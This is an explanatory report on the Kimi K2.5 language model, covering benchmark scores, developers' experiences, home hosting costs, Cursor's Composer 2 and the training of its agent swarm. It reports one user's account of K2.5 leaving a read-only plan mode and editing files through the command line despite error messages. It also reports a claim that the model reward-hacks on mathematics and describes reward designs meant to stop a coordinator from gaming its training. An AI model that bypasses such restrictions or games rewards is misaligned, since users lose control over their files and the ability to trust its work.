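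K2.5 scored 46 per cent, against 43 for K2 Thinking, 64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 70 for Gemini 3 Pro and 72 for GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz called this "very telling".

The gaps between K2.5 and the American models are too large to come from one or two unlucky tasks, even though the test has only seventeen. Each task contributes at most 5.9 points to the average, so to end up 26 points behind GPT-5.2, K2.5 must have done worse on at least five tasks, and probably on many more. Its three-point gain over K2 Thinking is much less secure, because a better result on a single task could produce it. WeirdML's published 95 per cent confidence intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs, not the choice of tasks.

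WeirdML also ranks some models in an unexpected order. According to Aigazine, K2 Thinking scored below the much smaller gpt-oss-120b but above Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. A low score is therefore a sign of weakness at this kind of work, but not necessarily at others.

Scores also depend on the setup. In standard WeirdML, a model cannot look at the data before it submits a program. Ihle later tested two models, but not K2.5, on a variant called Agentic WeirdML, which let them explore the data and test their code first. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 76.4 to 87.9 per cent and GPT-5.5 from 84.9 to 88.3, which cut the gap between them from 8.5 points to 0.4. K2.5 might also have gained a lot, since tools had helped it more than its rivals on Humanity's Last Exam, but it started from a much lower score.

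### Writing, Haskell and a scanned document

K2.5 did well on Longform Creative Writing, according to Mowshowitz, who noted that earlier Kimi models had been good at this too. The test belongs to EQ-Bench, a group of benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* describes the related test for shorter pieces, in which each model answers 32 prompts three times and the judge scores the answers against a list of criteria and compares them in pairs. A language model can judge far more fiction than a panel of people could, but its ratings may differ from theirs.

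Results were less favorable on NC-Bench, another small benchmark. Its *moonshotai/kimi-k2.5* lists 61.9 per cent for creative writing, K2.5's lowest score in any category, compared with 87 per cent for following rules and 100 per cent for mathematics. High scores may be harder to achieve in writing, so 61.9 per cent is not necessarily poor for a language model.

Mowshowitz also reported that K2.5 was "only a bit behind" on the Haskell LLM Benchmark. Haskell is a programming language with strict rules and relatively few users, so models are trained on less of it than of Python. In February, the programmer Benjamin Thomas (2026) ran a separate Haskell test with puzzles from Advent of Code, an annual programming contest. Eleven models attempted ten puzzle parts with thinking switched off. K2.5 solved all ten and was usually a little slower than the best models. Thomas described its performance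 as "solid mid-pack".

Six other models also solved all ten parts, so the test could not show which of the seven was the most capable. Ten correct answers are also limited evidence, because a model that solves three-quarters of such puzzles would still get all ten right about 6 per cent of the time.

Four days later, Thomas repeated the exercise in 12 programming languages under stricter rules. A model that gave a wrong answer or took longer than two minutes was eliminated for the rest of that language. K2.5 scored 52 out of 120 and came seventh of ten, far behind Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 93. K2.5 again got full marks in Haskell.

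The elimination rule made K2.5 look worse than it was, because its eight failures kept it from attempting another 60 parts. It solved 52 of the 60 parts it tried, or 87 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93 of 96, or 97 per cent. Six of K2.5's eight failures were timeouts, which may reflect the speed of the service as much as the model's ability. The rule was just as harsh on other models. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, had solved all ten Haskell parts in the first test and was often the fastest, but in this one it ran out of time on the second part and scored one.

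Nathan Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast, asked K2.5 to transcribe a scanned document, a task on which he had previously seen a "massive gap" between American and Chinese models. K2.5 closed most of that gap, matching Gemini 3 and coming just short of Claude Opus 4.5. Labenz gave no score, and the document may have suited K2.5 by chance. However, the result is consistent with K2.5's score of 92 per cent on the text-reading test OCRBench, the highest in Moonshot's comparison.

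A user called Medo42 had a worse experience with a private set of problems that did not involve tools. K2.5's first program in a coding test produced no results, and a corrected version was mediocre. Medo42 felt the model was a year behind the frontier and found its vision "nowhere near Gemini 3", the opposite of Labenz's finding. The two may have used very different images, so both could be right.

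### Whether K2.5 did better on familiar tests

Results such as WeirdML's led some people to suspect that K2.5 was better at well-known benchmarks than at unfamiliar work. This could happen without cheating, because a developer may train a model on many problems like those in popular benchmarks, and the skill may not carry over to other kinds of problems.

K2.5 trailed the best rival by much more on WeirdML than on better-known tests. The gap was 26 points on WeirdML, but only 4 on the science test GPQA Diamond, where K2.5 scored 88 per cent and the best rival 92. Part of the difference arises because scores near 100 per cent leave little room for a gap, so it is fairer to compare how far each model fell short of full marks. On GPQA Diamond, K2.5 fell short by 12 points, 1.5 times the rival's 8. On WeirdML, it fell short by 54 points, 1.9 times the rival's 28. K2.5 still did relatively worse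 on WeirdML, but the difference between the two tests is smaller by this measure.

Familiarity cannot explain all of K2.5's weak results, because its poor factual recall also showed on well-known public tests such as SimpleQA Verified.

K2.5 also did well on some material that it is unlikely to have seen, such as Labenz's document. The Vision Arena is a better example, because many people supplied the images and questions. K2.5 was the best open-weight model there in March. The Advent of Code puzzles came out in December 2025, shortly before K2.5's release. In a forum discussion, *Benchmarking Haskell LLM proficiency with AOC puzzles* (2026), Thomas accepted that newer models might have trained on the puzzles, but reported similar results from models tested in December, when the puzzles were new.

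Thomas's results in 12 languages offer another check on whether K2.5 depended heavily on familiarity. If it did, it should have done best in the most common languages. It got full marks in the widely used Python and Rust, but also in the less common Haskell and Racket. It was eliminated after one part in Java and Ruby, both very common. It had trouble with ReScript, a rare language that converts to JavaScript. Thomas found that in an earlier run it had filled three of seven solution files with ordinary JavaScript. But in the strict test it scored two in ReScript, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. K2.5 solved only four parts of the strict test in Elm, another niche language, though every model coped with Elm when Thomas had earlier supplied a working template.

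The fairest comparison would use old and new problems of the same type, with the same models and the same harness. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench come closest to this. On SWE-bench Verified's older problems, K2.5 still did well without Moonshot's harness. According to Willison, it made the top ten in a February run that gave every model the same instructions. On SWE-rebench's new problems, it fell well behind GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. This fits the suspicion, though the small sample and K2 Thinking's better result weaken the evidence.

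These results give reason to doubt that K2.5 was as close to the best American models as its scores on popular coding and science tests implied, but they do not show that it was generally worse at new tasks. They are at least as consistent with K2.5 being good at reading images and building web pages, but weak at recalling facts and at designing machine-learning programs without a chance to explore the data.

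## What developers found when they used it

Programmers who tried K2.5 in their own work mostly found it better than any open-weight model they had used. They disagreed about whether it could replace Claude Opus 4.5, the model they most often compared it with. The happiest users were building simple web applications or running agents that make many tool calls. Several people who asked it to change an existing program had to correct a lot of mistakes. In March, the American company Cursor built a commercial coding model on K2.5 and published measurements of K2.5 before and after Cursor trained it further.

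### Writing code

Most of these programmers ran K2.5 in a coding harness, which lets a model read a project's files, edit them and run commands. The OpenCode harness works with models from many companies, and Kimi CLI is Moonshot's own harness. Anthropic makes Claude Code for its Claude models, but users can connect it to other models.

Many accounts appeared in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, a Hacker News discussion from the days after the release. A user called zeroxfe ran K2.5 in OpenCode through Moonshot's service for several days and felt for the first time that an open model competed with the big companies' models. It finished complex tasks that GLM-4.7 had failed. Another user, rubslopes, switched between Opus and K2.5 for a few days and found them equally good at "CRUD webapps", programs that mainly create, read, update and delete records in a database. A third, viraptor, deleted code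 from a project, asked K2.5 to rewrite it using the project's tests as a guide, and felt that the result was close to Opus.

Both kinds of job suit a model that is slightly less careful than the best. Database applications follow patterns found in thousands of public projects, and the model can use a set of tests to detect its mistakes.

A user named extr gave K2.5 written specifications for changes to a company's TypeScript service. It had to go back and fix type errors and broken tests far more often than Opus 4.5, which made almost no errors. When extr showed K2.5's code to Opus and said only that it looked "sloppy", Opus quickly cleaned it up. Another user, timwheeler, watched K2.5 "bumbling around" in OpenCode on tasks that Claude handled easily, though the model may not have been to blame. One reply pointed out that OpenCode had released an update the day before that greatly improved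 K2.5's performance, and another suggested that the free version might be a quantized copy.

A user called eknkc described two failures. In a code review, K2.5 recommended making a method static when it already was, a kind of mistake eknkc had never seen from Opus 4.5. The other failure happened in OpenCode's plan mode, which blocks the editing tools so that the model can only propose changes. K2.5 wrote a plan and then started to carry it out, changing files through the command line despite error messages that explained the restriction. The code was acceptable, so eknkc let it finish. But anyone who relies on plan mode to protect their files would consider this a serious fault, both in the model and in a harness that left the command line open.

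Mowshowitz quoted similar complaints in his review. A user called typebulb found K2.5 verbose in its reasoning and its code. K2.5 could simplify the code when asked, but Opus and Gemini got the same task right the first time.

Composio's *Kimi K2.5 vs. Opus 4.5* (2026) compares the two models on two tasks. Composio sells software that connects agents to other services. Its reviewer ran both models in Claude Code, with K2.5 hosted on Ollama Cloud, and kept each model's best of three attempts at each task.

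The first task was to build a web application with a 3D globe, search, pins and measuring tools. K2.5 and Opus both produced first drafts with serious errors. K2.5 needed about 29 minutes for its draft and 10 more for repairs, while Opus needed 23 and 7. The second task was to add user accounts to the finished application and show signed-in users on the globe. Opus took about 40 minutes, and everything worked. K2.5 tried to run a server-only package in the browser, and its login code was so flawed that the reviewer told it to use something simpler. Its repairs then made the globe disappear, and the reviewer gave up after about 24 minutes.

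By then, K2.5 had written 24,300 tokens in its failed attempt, and Opus wrote 21,600. At the prices in the post, that output cost about 6 cents for K2.5 and 54 cents for Opus.

The test setup probably favored Opus. Claude Code is designed for Anthropic's models, and zeroxfe had found that K2.5 failed in it too often. The post also carelessly swaps the two models' verdicts in its summary and sometimes calls the Anthropic model Opus 4.6. But the outcome resembles extr's experience, with K2.5 close to Opus when writing a new program and well behind when changing an existing one.

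Andrew Mead, who writes the Vector Lab newsletter, placed K2.5 in the top tier on benchmarks but one tier lower in real use, alongside GLM-4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He planned to keep using GLM-4.7 for cheap coding and preferred K2.5 for everything else. Several people on Hacker News, however, thought K2.5 was much better at code than GLM-4.7, another open-weight model.

### Tool use and longer jobs

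Accounts of K2.5 as an agent were more favorable. Eleanor Berger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used it through OpenCode's hosting service. At first she called it "surprisingly capable" at coding, tool calls and general tasks, but thought it lacked some of the finesse of the best proprietary models. The next day she decided her praise had been too muted. After a full day of coding and agent work, she said she would be "absolutely fine" using only K2.5, without Claude, GPT or Gemini. She was most impressed by its tool calls and by how it repeatedly acted and checked the result. She still rated its writing below Opus's.

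Jiayuan Zhang spent a day using K2.5 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. His impression was that it could do almost 90 per cent of what Opus 4.5 could, mostly in coding, for $30 a month instead of $200. He could not say what the missing 10 per cent was, and added that he should perhaps look into the quality of the code. Moonshot's product account nevertheless turned his estimate into a slogan that promised 90 per cent of Opus at a seventh of the price.

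On launch day, Willison asked K2.5 to divide a software project into ten tasks for agents working in parallel. The project was a plugin that would upload files to online storage and record them in a database. K2.5 produced ten realistic tasks and worked out which depended on others. This tested only planning, because Willison did not have agents carry out the tasks.

The choice of harness affected the cost as well as the quality of the work. One person in the Hacker News discussion saw OpenCode make about ten requests in a few minutes where Kimi CLI made two or three. Another user, who ran Kimi CLI for hours at a time, said it gradually used up the machine's memory and became so slow that they stopped using it.

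Two weeks after the release, the machine-learning researcher Maxime Labonne (2026) reassessed the model in *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?*. He considered it strong at coding, especially at building the visible part of a website or turning an image into code, which matches its high rankings in Code Arena and DesignArena. He also reported that developers had built complete projects with it for about an eighth of the cost of using Opus, and that trials of the swarm had gone well until people tried to edit the results.

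Labonne's main criticism was that K2.5 used too many tokens. From its total on the Artificial Analysis index, he concluded that it used six times as many per task as comparable models. That is too harsh, because some of those models answer without reasoning first. The cost of running the index is a better guide to how much cheaper K2.5 was. K2.5 cost about an eighth as much as Opus 4.5 per output token, but about a quarter as much to run on the whole index.

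### Mathematics, writing and web research

A user called Chaitin's goose tried K2.5 on mathematics and described it as "a master reward hacker". Reward hacking means earning a training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Training on mathematics often rewards a model when its final answer is correct, which can reinforce guessing, or asserting a step instead of proving it, when the answer turns out to be right.

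The complaint is plausible, but Chaitin's goose gave no example to support it and had tested the model only "a bit". An invalid proof could also be an ordinary mistake, and a user who sees only the output can't easily tell the difference. K2.5's score of 96 per cent on the AIME 2025 competition problems doesn't settle the question, because AIME scores are based only on final answers.

Medo42, who got the disappointing coding and vision results described above, also asked K2.5 about the physics of an imaginary world. It answered in odd, pseudo-academic prose and showed no "big model smell", a slang term for the breadth and subtlety that people associate with very large models. Medo42 ran these tests without tools, so they left out one of K2.5's main strengths, but they are still a fair warning for anyone who wants to use it as a plain chatbot.

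Opinions of its writing were mixed. A programmer who had K2.5 and Opus draft the same specifications found Opus technically sharper but preferred K2.5's explanations. Others missed the blunt style of the original K2 and thought K2.5 sounded more like ChatGPT or Gemini. Mead noticed the same change and thought Moonshot had gained better performance on agent tasks in exchange.

The harshest review appeared in February on an angel investor's blog, Tremendous, which described the model as slow and stupid. The investor made three requests in Moonshot's own app, none of them about coding. The first was for new AI tools that would help an investor, and K2.5 mostly listed well-known products, though it had a couple of decent ideas. The second used the app's Deep Research feature to look up background on a startup. It was still running after about 20 minutes, when the investor gave up and did the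 research by hand. For the third, K2.5 gave a price of $210 for a parka that was selling for $400. The investor graded the three results a C and two Fs, and gave the model a D overall.

The reviewer had liked K2 in November, so the review seems unlikely to reflect hostility to Moonshot. But it covers only three requests and judges the app, its search tool and Moonshot's servers together with the model. The wrong price is an error whichever part caused it. The long wait may have had more to do with the servers or the research feature than the model, because K2.5's speed varied greatly between hosts. Mead listed it at 30 tokens per second on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, while Labonne gave 283 for one host, Fireworks, and 336 for another, Baseten.

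### How far to trust these accounts

The people who wrote about K2.5 were not a random sample of its users. Someone who wants open-weight models to succeed is more likely to try a new one in its first week and post about it, while a user who finds it unremarkable may go back to Claude and write nothing. Mowshowitz and Labonne also chose which posts to quote, and some of their evidence overlaps. Labonne describes sceptics who say that K2.5 writes too much code and simplifies it when asked, while its rivals get it right first time. This closely follows typebulb's comment, so it should not count as a separate finding.

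Most trials lasted between an hour and a few days, which is long enough to notice a model's speed and style but perhaps not to find faults that appear only when someone has to maintain the program. Few people gave two models the same job, and those who did often changed the harness too. One user had K2.5 write code in OpenCode and Opus check it in Claude Code, which does not compare the models because they did different jobs in different harnesses.

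A single careful report can show that a failure is possible, as when one user found that K2.5 could work around plan mode, but it would take many recorded sessions to learn how often this happens. Conclusions are most reliable when enthusiasts and critics share them. Berger thought K2.5 lacked finesse and Composio found its repairs fragile, but both considered it a strong model.

Hacker News user moffkalast proposed a better test, in which 30 people would try every model in their own work for a week and report a month later which ones they still used. Nobody in the discussion had done this. Companies that pay for a model or build a product on it come somewhat closer to such a test.

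### Running it at home

Some people ran K2.5 on their own machines. Mowshowitz quotes Alex Cheema, who connected two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each and got 24 tokens per second. Critics put the cost of the hardware at $20,000 to $22,000. Fred Oliveira noted that $22,000 would pay for about nine years of Anthropic's $200-a-month plan, and another user said 24 tokens per second would be "crippling" for their work. In thinking mode, K2.5 averaged 24,000 tokens per text question on Humanity's Last Exam, which would take almost 17 minutes at that speed.

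Paying Moonshot to host the same model was also far cheaper. Two Mac Studios running day and night would produce about 2.1 million tokens a day, which Moonshot sold for $6.22. Counting only output, it would take more than nine years to recover the computers' $22,000 cost, not including electricity. Counting input as well would shorten that period, but few people would keep the computers busy all the time, and any idle time would lengthen it.

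Hosts can charge so little because they serve many people at once. For each token, the computer reads from memory the 32 billion parameters in use, which take up about 16 gigabytes in the model's four-bit format. A host can read an expert's parameters once and apply them to tokens from several users, while a home computer serving one person applies each read to far fewer tokens.

Cheaper machines were much slower. In *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5*, the Hacker News discussion of the launch, johndough estimated that an ordinary computer reading the experts from a fast solid-state drive would produce one token every few seconds. In March, Willison reported that Daniel Isaac had reached about 1.7 tokens per second with a similar method on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. A commenter in the other Hacker News discussion estimated that a server with four Nvidia H200 chips, which could run the model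 at full speed, would cost about $200,000.

Developers could also save money by quantizing the model more heavily. A version with about 1.8 bits per parameter takes up 240 gigabytes and can produce around 10 tokens per second on a machine with one 24-gigabyte graphics card and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Some users objected that people who advertise such setups rarely measure how much quality the model loses. That objection does not apply to Cheema's computers, which had room for the original four-bit version.

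Clément Miao defended home use, arguing that it was getting cheaper, that a model of this quality would meet 80 per cent of needs, and that open weights allow more customization. Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He had bought a Mac Studio to run an earlier Chinese model, with a grant that covered about 60 per cent of the price, but found no practical reason to run the model on it. A good reason to run K2.5 at home is that the data never leaves the machine. A reader of his review warned that Moonshot's own website trained on users' prompts by default and offered no way to opt out. People with that concern could also choose a host that promised not to keep their data, without buying any hardware.

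### Demand for hosted copies

Hosts soon had more customers for K2.5 than they could serve. The developer dax, who was buying capacity from several hosts, reported that all of them were overloaded and had asked for lower usage. Mowshowitz took the shortage as a sign that K2.5 had exceeded expectations and that prices had not risen enough to balance supply and demand.

Part of the demand came from free offers. OpenCode gave K2.5 away for a week, sponsored by a host. Kilo Code, another coding tool, did the same, and Labonne reports that use there passed 50 billion tokens a day. That equals about 48,000 of the jobs priced earlier, each with a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, and Moonshot would have charged about $17,000 a day for them. The figure shows that many people wanted to try the model, but it is weak evidence of how many would have paid. According to Mowshowitz, the early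 burst of use passed and K2.5 became one of several models that people used in rotation.

The shortage also makes the early reviews harder to interpret, because overloaded hosts respond slowly. Mowshowitz warned that configuration errors were already common enough to make early tests of open-weight models unreliable.

### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular code editor with built-in AI agents, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor advertised the model's "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention K2.5. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn discovered within hours that Composer 2 was based on K2.5. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer, read the outgoing request and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" stands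 for reinforcement learning. Cursor soon blocked this way of reading its requests, but its vice-president Lee Robinson confirmed the finding and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", which understates what Cursor did. In a post that Dataconomy reproduced, Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base model. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as K2.5's.

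The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Composer 2 from K2.5 in two main stages. Cursor first continued K2.5's general training on a large collection of text that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a close copy of the Cursor editor, with the same tools customers' agents would have. The model also learned to summarise its work when its memory filled up, and training rewarded summaries that led to good results.

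Cursor also penalised wasted effort, using this formula:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model uses, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises with *x*, but each extra unit of effort adds (1 + *kx*)<sup>−*q*</sup>, which shrinks as the job gets longer. The same extra effort therefore adds more to the penalty on an easy request than on a long job. This discourages the verbosity that Labonne and typebulb complained about in K2.5, whether or not Cursor had that in mind.

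Cursor's report also gives results for the original K2.5 on CursorBench, a private set of tasks from its engineers' work. The tasks are larger and vaguer than most public benchmark problems. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench, and the median request is 390 characters. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. Cursor ran SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, in its own harness, and the last column gives the score each model's developer reported.

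| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's harness | SWE-bench Multilingual, developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | same as Cursor's |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 68.3 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 73.0 |

K2.5 was about three points behind Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, according to the scores published by each model's developer. It was almost nine points behind in Cursor's harness, and more than twelve behind on CursorBench. These wider gaps support the users who found K2.5 weaker on large existing programs, and add to the suspicion that Moonshot's harness had inflated the model's scores. But K2.5 wasn't trained in Cursor's harness, and Cursor had an interest in showing that the model it built on K2.5 was a large improvement. Outsiders can't check the CursorBench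 scores because the tasks are private.

Moonshot and its employees gave different accounts of whether Cursor had permission to use K2.5. In *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, the blogger deepakness recounts that several Moonshot employees posted that Cursor had not asked them for a licence, then deleted the posts. On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it used K2.5 through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership", in a statement that Willison quotes in full. The employees may not have known about that arrangement. Some people speculated that Cursor had paid only after the posts spread, but deepakness offers no evidence for this.

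Moonshot's statement addressed whether Cursor had permission to use K2.5, but not whether it had properly credited the model. Cursor, valued at $29.3 billion, probably earned enough that K2.5's public licence required it to display the model's name, and VentureBeat doubted that it had initially done so. Robinson said that Cursor was following the licence. The partnership may have replaced the public terms, but Moonshot did not say so. Cursor named K2.5 in a post on its own forum announcing the next version, Composer 2.5.

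Cursor's choice is good evidence that K2.5 was a strong starting point for further training. The company spent heavily on that training and used the same base again for Composer 2.5. According to The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the new version rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a much lower price. The reuse is weaker evidence than the original choice, because Cursor had already adapted its systems to K2.5 and switching would have meant repeating much of that work.

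The choice does not show that K2.5 was close to Claude or GPT as Moonshot released it. Cursor could not download the weights of those models, so it had to choose from open-weight ones. It compared K2.5 with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, among others, in three tests:

| Model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | Tracking edits to a file (lower is better) | Predicting Cursor's private code (lower is better) |
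|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

K2.5 clearly beat DeepSeek in coding knowledge, but DeepSeek won the other two tests. Cursor chose K2.5 for its strong general performance and practical reasons, including how efficiently it ran on Cursor's systems. Cursor deliberately ignored agent benchmarks at this stage because reinforcement learning can change agent abilities drastically. Its choice is therefore weak evidence about the agent skills that Berger and Zhang had praised.

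VentureBeat attributed the decision largely to the lack of a Western alternative. OpenAI's largest open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with K2.5's 32 billion, and VentureBeat argued that this was too few for long coding jobs. Cursor did not give that reason in its report, but the three candidates it named were all Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found in November that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance companies wanted.

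Cursor may now stop using K2.5 for reasons unrelated to its quality. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, then told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, which it announced alongside Composer 2.5.

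## The agent swarm: the developer's experiment and users' trials

Agent Swarm lets K2.5 divide a large job among many agents that work at the same time. In Moonshot's tests, the swarm scored higher than a single agent and finished up to 4.5 times faster. Few outsiders could try it at first, and those who did gave mixed reports. In August, a Chinese research group published a benchmark that tested ten models as coordinators, and K2.5 ranked ninth.

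### How the swarm works

An ordinary agent takes one step at a time. In a swarm, one agent coordinates the others and has two extra tools. The first creates a subagent with a name and written instructions, and the second gives that subagent a task. Each subagent has its own memory and sends back a single message when it finishes. The web pages it read don't enter the coordinator's memory, so that memory fills up much more slowly.

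The Kimi Team gives an example that uses 32 recordings of a video game, 24 hours in total. The coordinator created a subagent for each recording, and these subagents extracted frames and noted the main events. It then read their notes, created nine more subagents to extract short clips, and built a web page. Moonshot says that K2.5 decides for itself how to divide a job, but in its written reasoning for this example, K2.5 cites a file with instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos.

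### Training the coordinator

Developers had built teams of agents before, usually by writing the division of labour into the surrounding software. Labonne believed K2.5 was the first open-weight model trained to divide agent work itself. Moonshot did this with reinforcement learning. In each training task, the coordinator assigned work to subagents and used their replies to produce an answer. Training updated only the coordinator's parameters, while the subagents ran on saved earlier versions of the model that stayed fixed.

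Moonshot froze the subagents because it is hard to tell which agent caused a good or bad result. A wrong final answer may come from a bad division of the work or from one subagent's mistake, and an answer can be correct despite several mistakes. If the coordinator and subagents had all learned at once, training could have rewarded or punished the wrong part. With the subagents frozen, the coordinator could treat their replies like any other tool result. Moonshot began with small subagents to save computing power and moved to larger ones later.

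The reward had three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

PARL stands for parallel-agent reinforcement learning, Moonshot's name for the method. The first term rewards the coordinator for creating subagents, and the second rewards it when they finish their subtasks. The two λ values set how much these extra rewards count. The last term, *r*<sub>perf</sub>, measures success on the whole task.

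If Moonshot had rewarded only success, the coordinator could have learned never to delegate. A coordinator that is still bad at dividing work may score better by doing everything itself, and training would then reinforce this. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse" and prevents it by also rewarding the coordinator for creating subagents.

The coordinator can collect that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do. The reward for finished subtasks reduces the incentive to do this, but the coordinator could still hand out trivial subtasks that always get finished. Moonshot therefore lowered both λ values to zero during training, so that by the end only success on the task counted.

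The training tasks also favoured delegation, because a single agent would struggle to finish them within its step limit. They included searches across many sources, analysis of long documents and bulk downloads. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. As training went on, the model's accuracy and the number of subagents working at once both rose.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls K2.5 the "most openly documented industrial instance" of a trained coordinator among the systems it covers. It adds that outsiders cannot reproduce the work in full, because Moonshot left out details of the data and the experiments. In particular, Moonshot did not report how K2.5 performs with the same two tools but without this training, so readers cannot tell how much the training added.

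### Critical steps

Moonshot limited the length of a job by its critical steps, which approximate how long the user has to wait:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\right)$$

Here *C* is the number of critical steps in a job with *T* stages. In stage *t*, the coordinator takes *m*<sub>*t*</sub> steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents. Subagent *i* in that group takes *s*<sub>*t*,*i*</sub> steps. The stage ends when the slowest subagent finishes, so only that subagent's steps are added to the coordinator's.

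Suppose a job has 20 lookups that take 10 steps each. A single agent needs 200 steps. A coordinator that starts 20 subagents at once needs about 11 critical steps, one of its own and 10 for the subagents. If one subagent gets stuck and takes 40 steps, the total rises to 41, even though the other 19 finished after 10.

The limit encourages the coordinator to shorten the longest branch of the work, but it does little to prevent waste in the other branches. In the example with the slow subagent, the subagents take 230 steps in total. If the other 19 had also taken 40 steps each, the total would have been 800 but the count of critical steps would still be 41, so that count is a poor measure of cost.

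### Moonshot's results

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests. In BrowseComp, an agent has to find obscure facts. In WideSearch, it fills in a table with facts from many web pages, and the score combines how accurate its entries are with how many of the required entries it found. The third test, Moonshot's own, covers web research, bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing more than 100,000 words.

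| Test | K2.5, one agent | K2.5, one agent that clears its context | K2.5 swarm | Claude Opus 4.5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 37.0 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not given | 79.0 | 76.2 |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6 | not given | 58.3 | 45.8 |

The swarm gained 17.8 points on BrowseComp, but a single agent gained 14.3 points just by clearing its context when it filled up, instead of failing the task. A swarm's agents run out of context less often because each subagent starts with an empty one. Most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp may therefore come from better use of context, and only the remaining 3.5 points from its other advantages.

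Even those 3.5 points are uncertain, because Moonshot ran BrowseComp only once in each mode. The swarm's half-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 77.9, means very little. Labonne also noted that similar scores were soon reported for two other open-weight models without a swarm. Qwen3.5 scored 78.6 with the same context-clearing method, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 76.3.

The WideSearch result is more reliable because Moonshot averaged four runs. But the single agent again failed any task that overflowed its context window, and without a score for an agent that clears its context, the 6.3-point gain can't be divided in the same way. The comparison with Claude is also uneven because Moonshot did not test a team of Opus agents. A single Opus agent beat a single K2.5 agent by 3.5 points, and K2.5 moved ahead only when a team of its agents competed against one Opus agent.

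The 16.7-point gain on the in-house test is hard to generalise from. Moonshot designed the tasks to reward parallel work, some resemble the ones it used in training, and outsiders can't run them. Labonne considered it an open question whether the training would help with ordinary work or mainly with research that splits easily into separate parts.

On WideSearch, Moonshot measured how long the single agent and the swarm each took to reach a given score. The swarm was three times as fast at a target of 30 per cent and 4.5 times as fast at 70 per cent. The single agent's time roughly quadrupled between those targets, while the swarm's stayed low. This makes sense because a higher score requires more table entries, which the swarm can look up at the same time.

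Moonshot may not have timed these runs with a clock. The technical report calls the measure execution time, but Moonshot's launch post describes the same savings as a reduction in critical steps, "translating to" a shorter wait. A count of steps leaves out delays from slow web pages and overloaded servers. The launch post also claims an 80 per cent cut in total running time, which would make the swarm five times as fast. A 4.5-fold speedup is a cut of 78 per cent, so the 80 per cent figure may be rounded.

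Some of the work in a job has to happen in order, so a hundred subagents do not make it a hundred times faster. If a share *s* of the job can't be divided, the greatest possible speedup is 1/*s*, however many agents take part. A limit of 4.5 would mean that about 22 per cent of the work is sequential. When Moonshot released K2.6 in April, it raised the maximum from 100 subagents to 300, but Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* still advertises a 4.5-fold speedup.

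### Who could try it, and what they found

At launch, Moonshot offered the swarm only as a beta on its website, for subscribers to its more expensive plans. In *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, the company called it "an early research preview". KDnuggets' later review, *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found*, reports that free users could run one agent task at a time and that full use of the swarm started at $39 a month.

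Downloading the model did not get around this restriction. Bhabra writes in *The swarm that designs itself* that the weights contain the learned ability to divide and delegate work, but the software that starts the subagents and collects their results is part of Moonshot's hosted product. Anyone else who wanted a swarm had to write that software. Labonne pointed out that the independent indices did not test the feature properly. Several early reviewers skipped it, including Berger, who otherwise praised K2.5 as an agent. Willison tested only whether the model could plan work for parallel agents.

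The published trials are few and brief. Mowshowitz, who had safety concerns about swarms, quoted two in his review. Simon Smith used the mode for a day and wrote that "the benchmarks don't lie". He could not understand how Moonshot had made something so powerful and easy to use before the big American companies did. Smith did not say in the comment what he asked the swarm to do, so it is evidence of little more than a good first impression.

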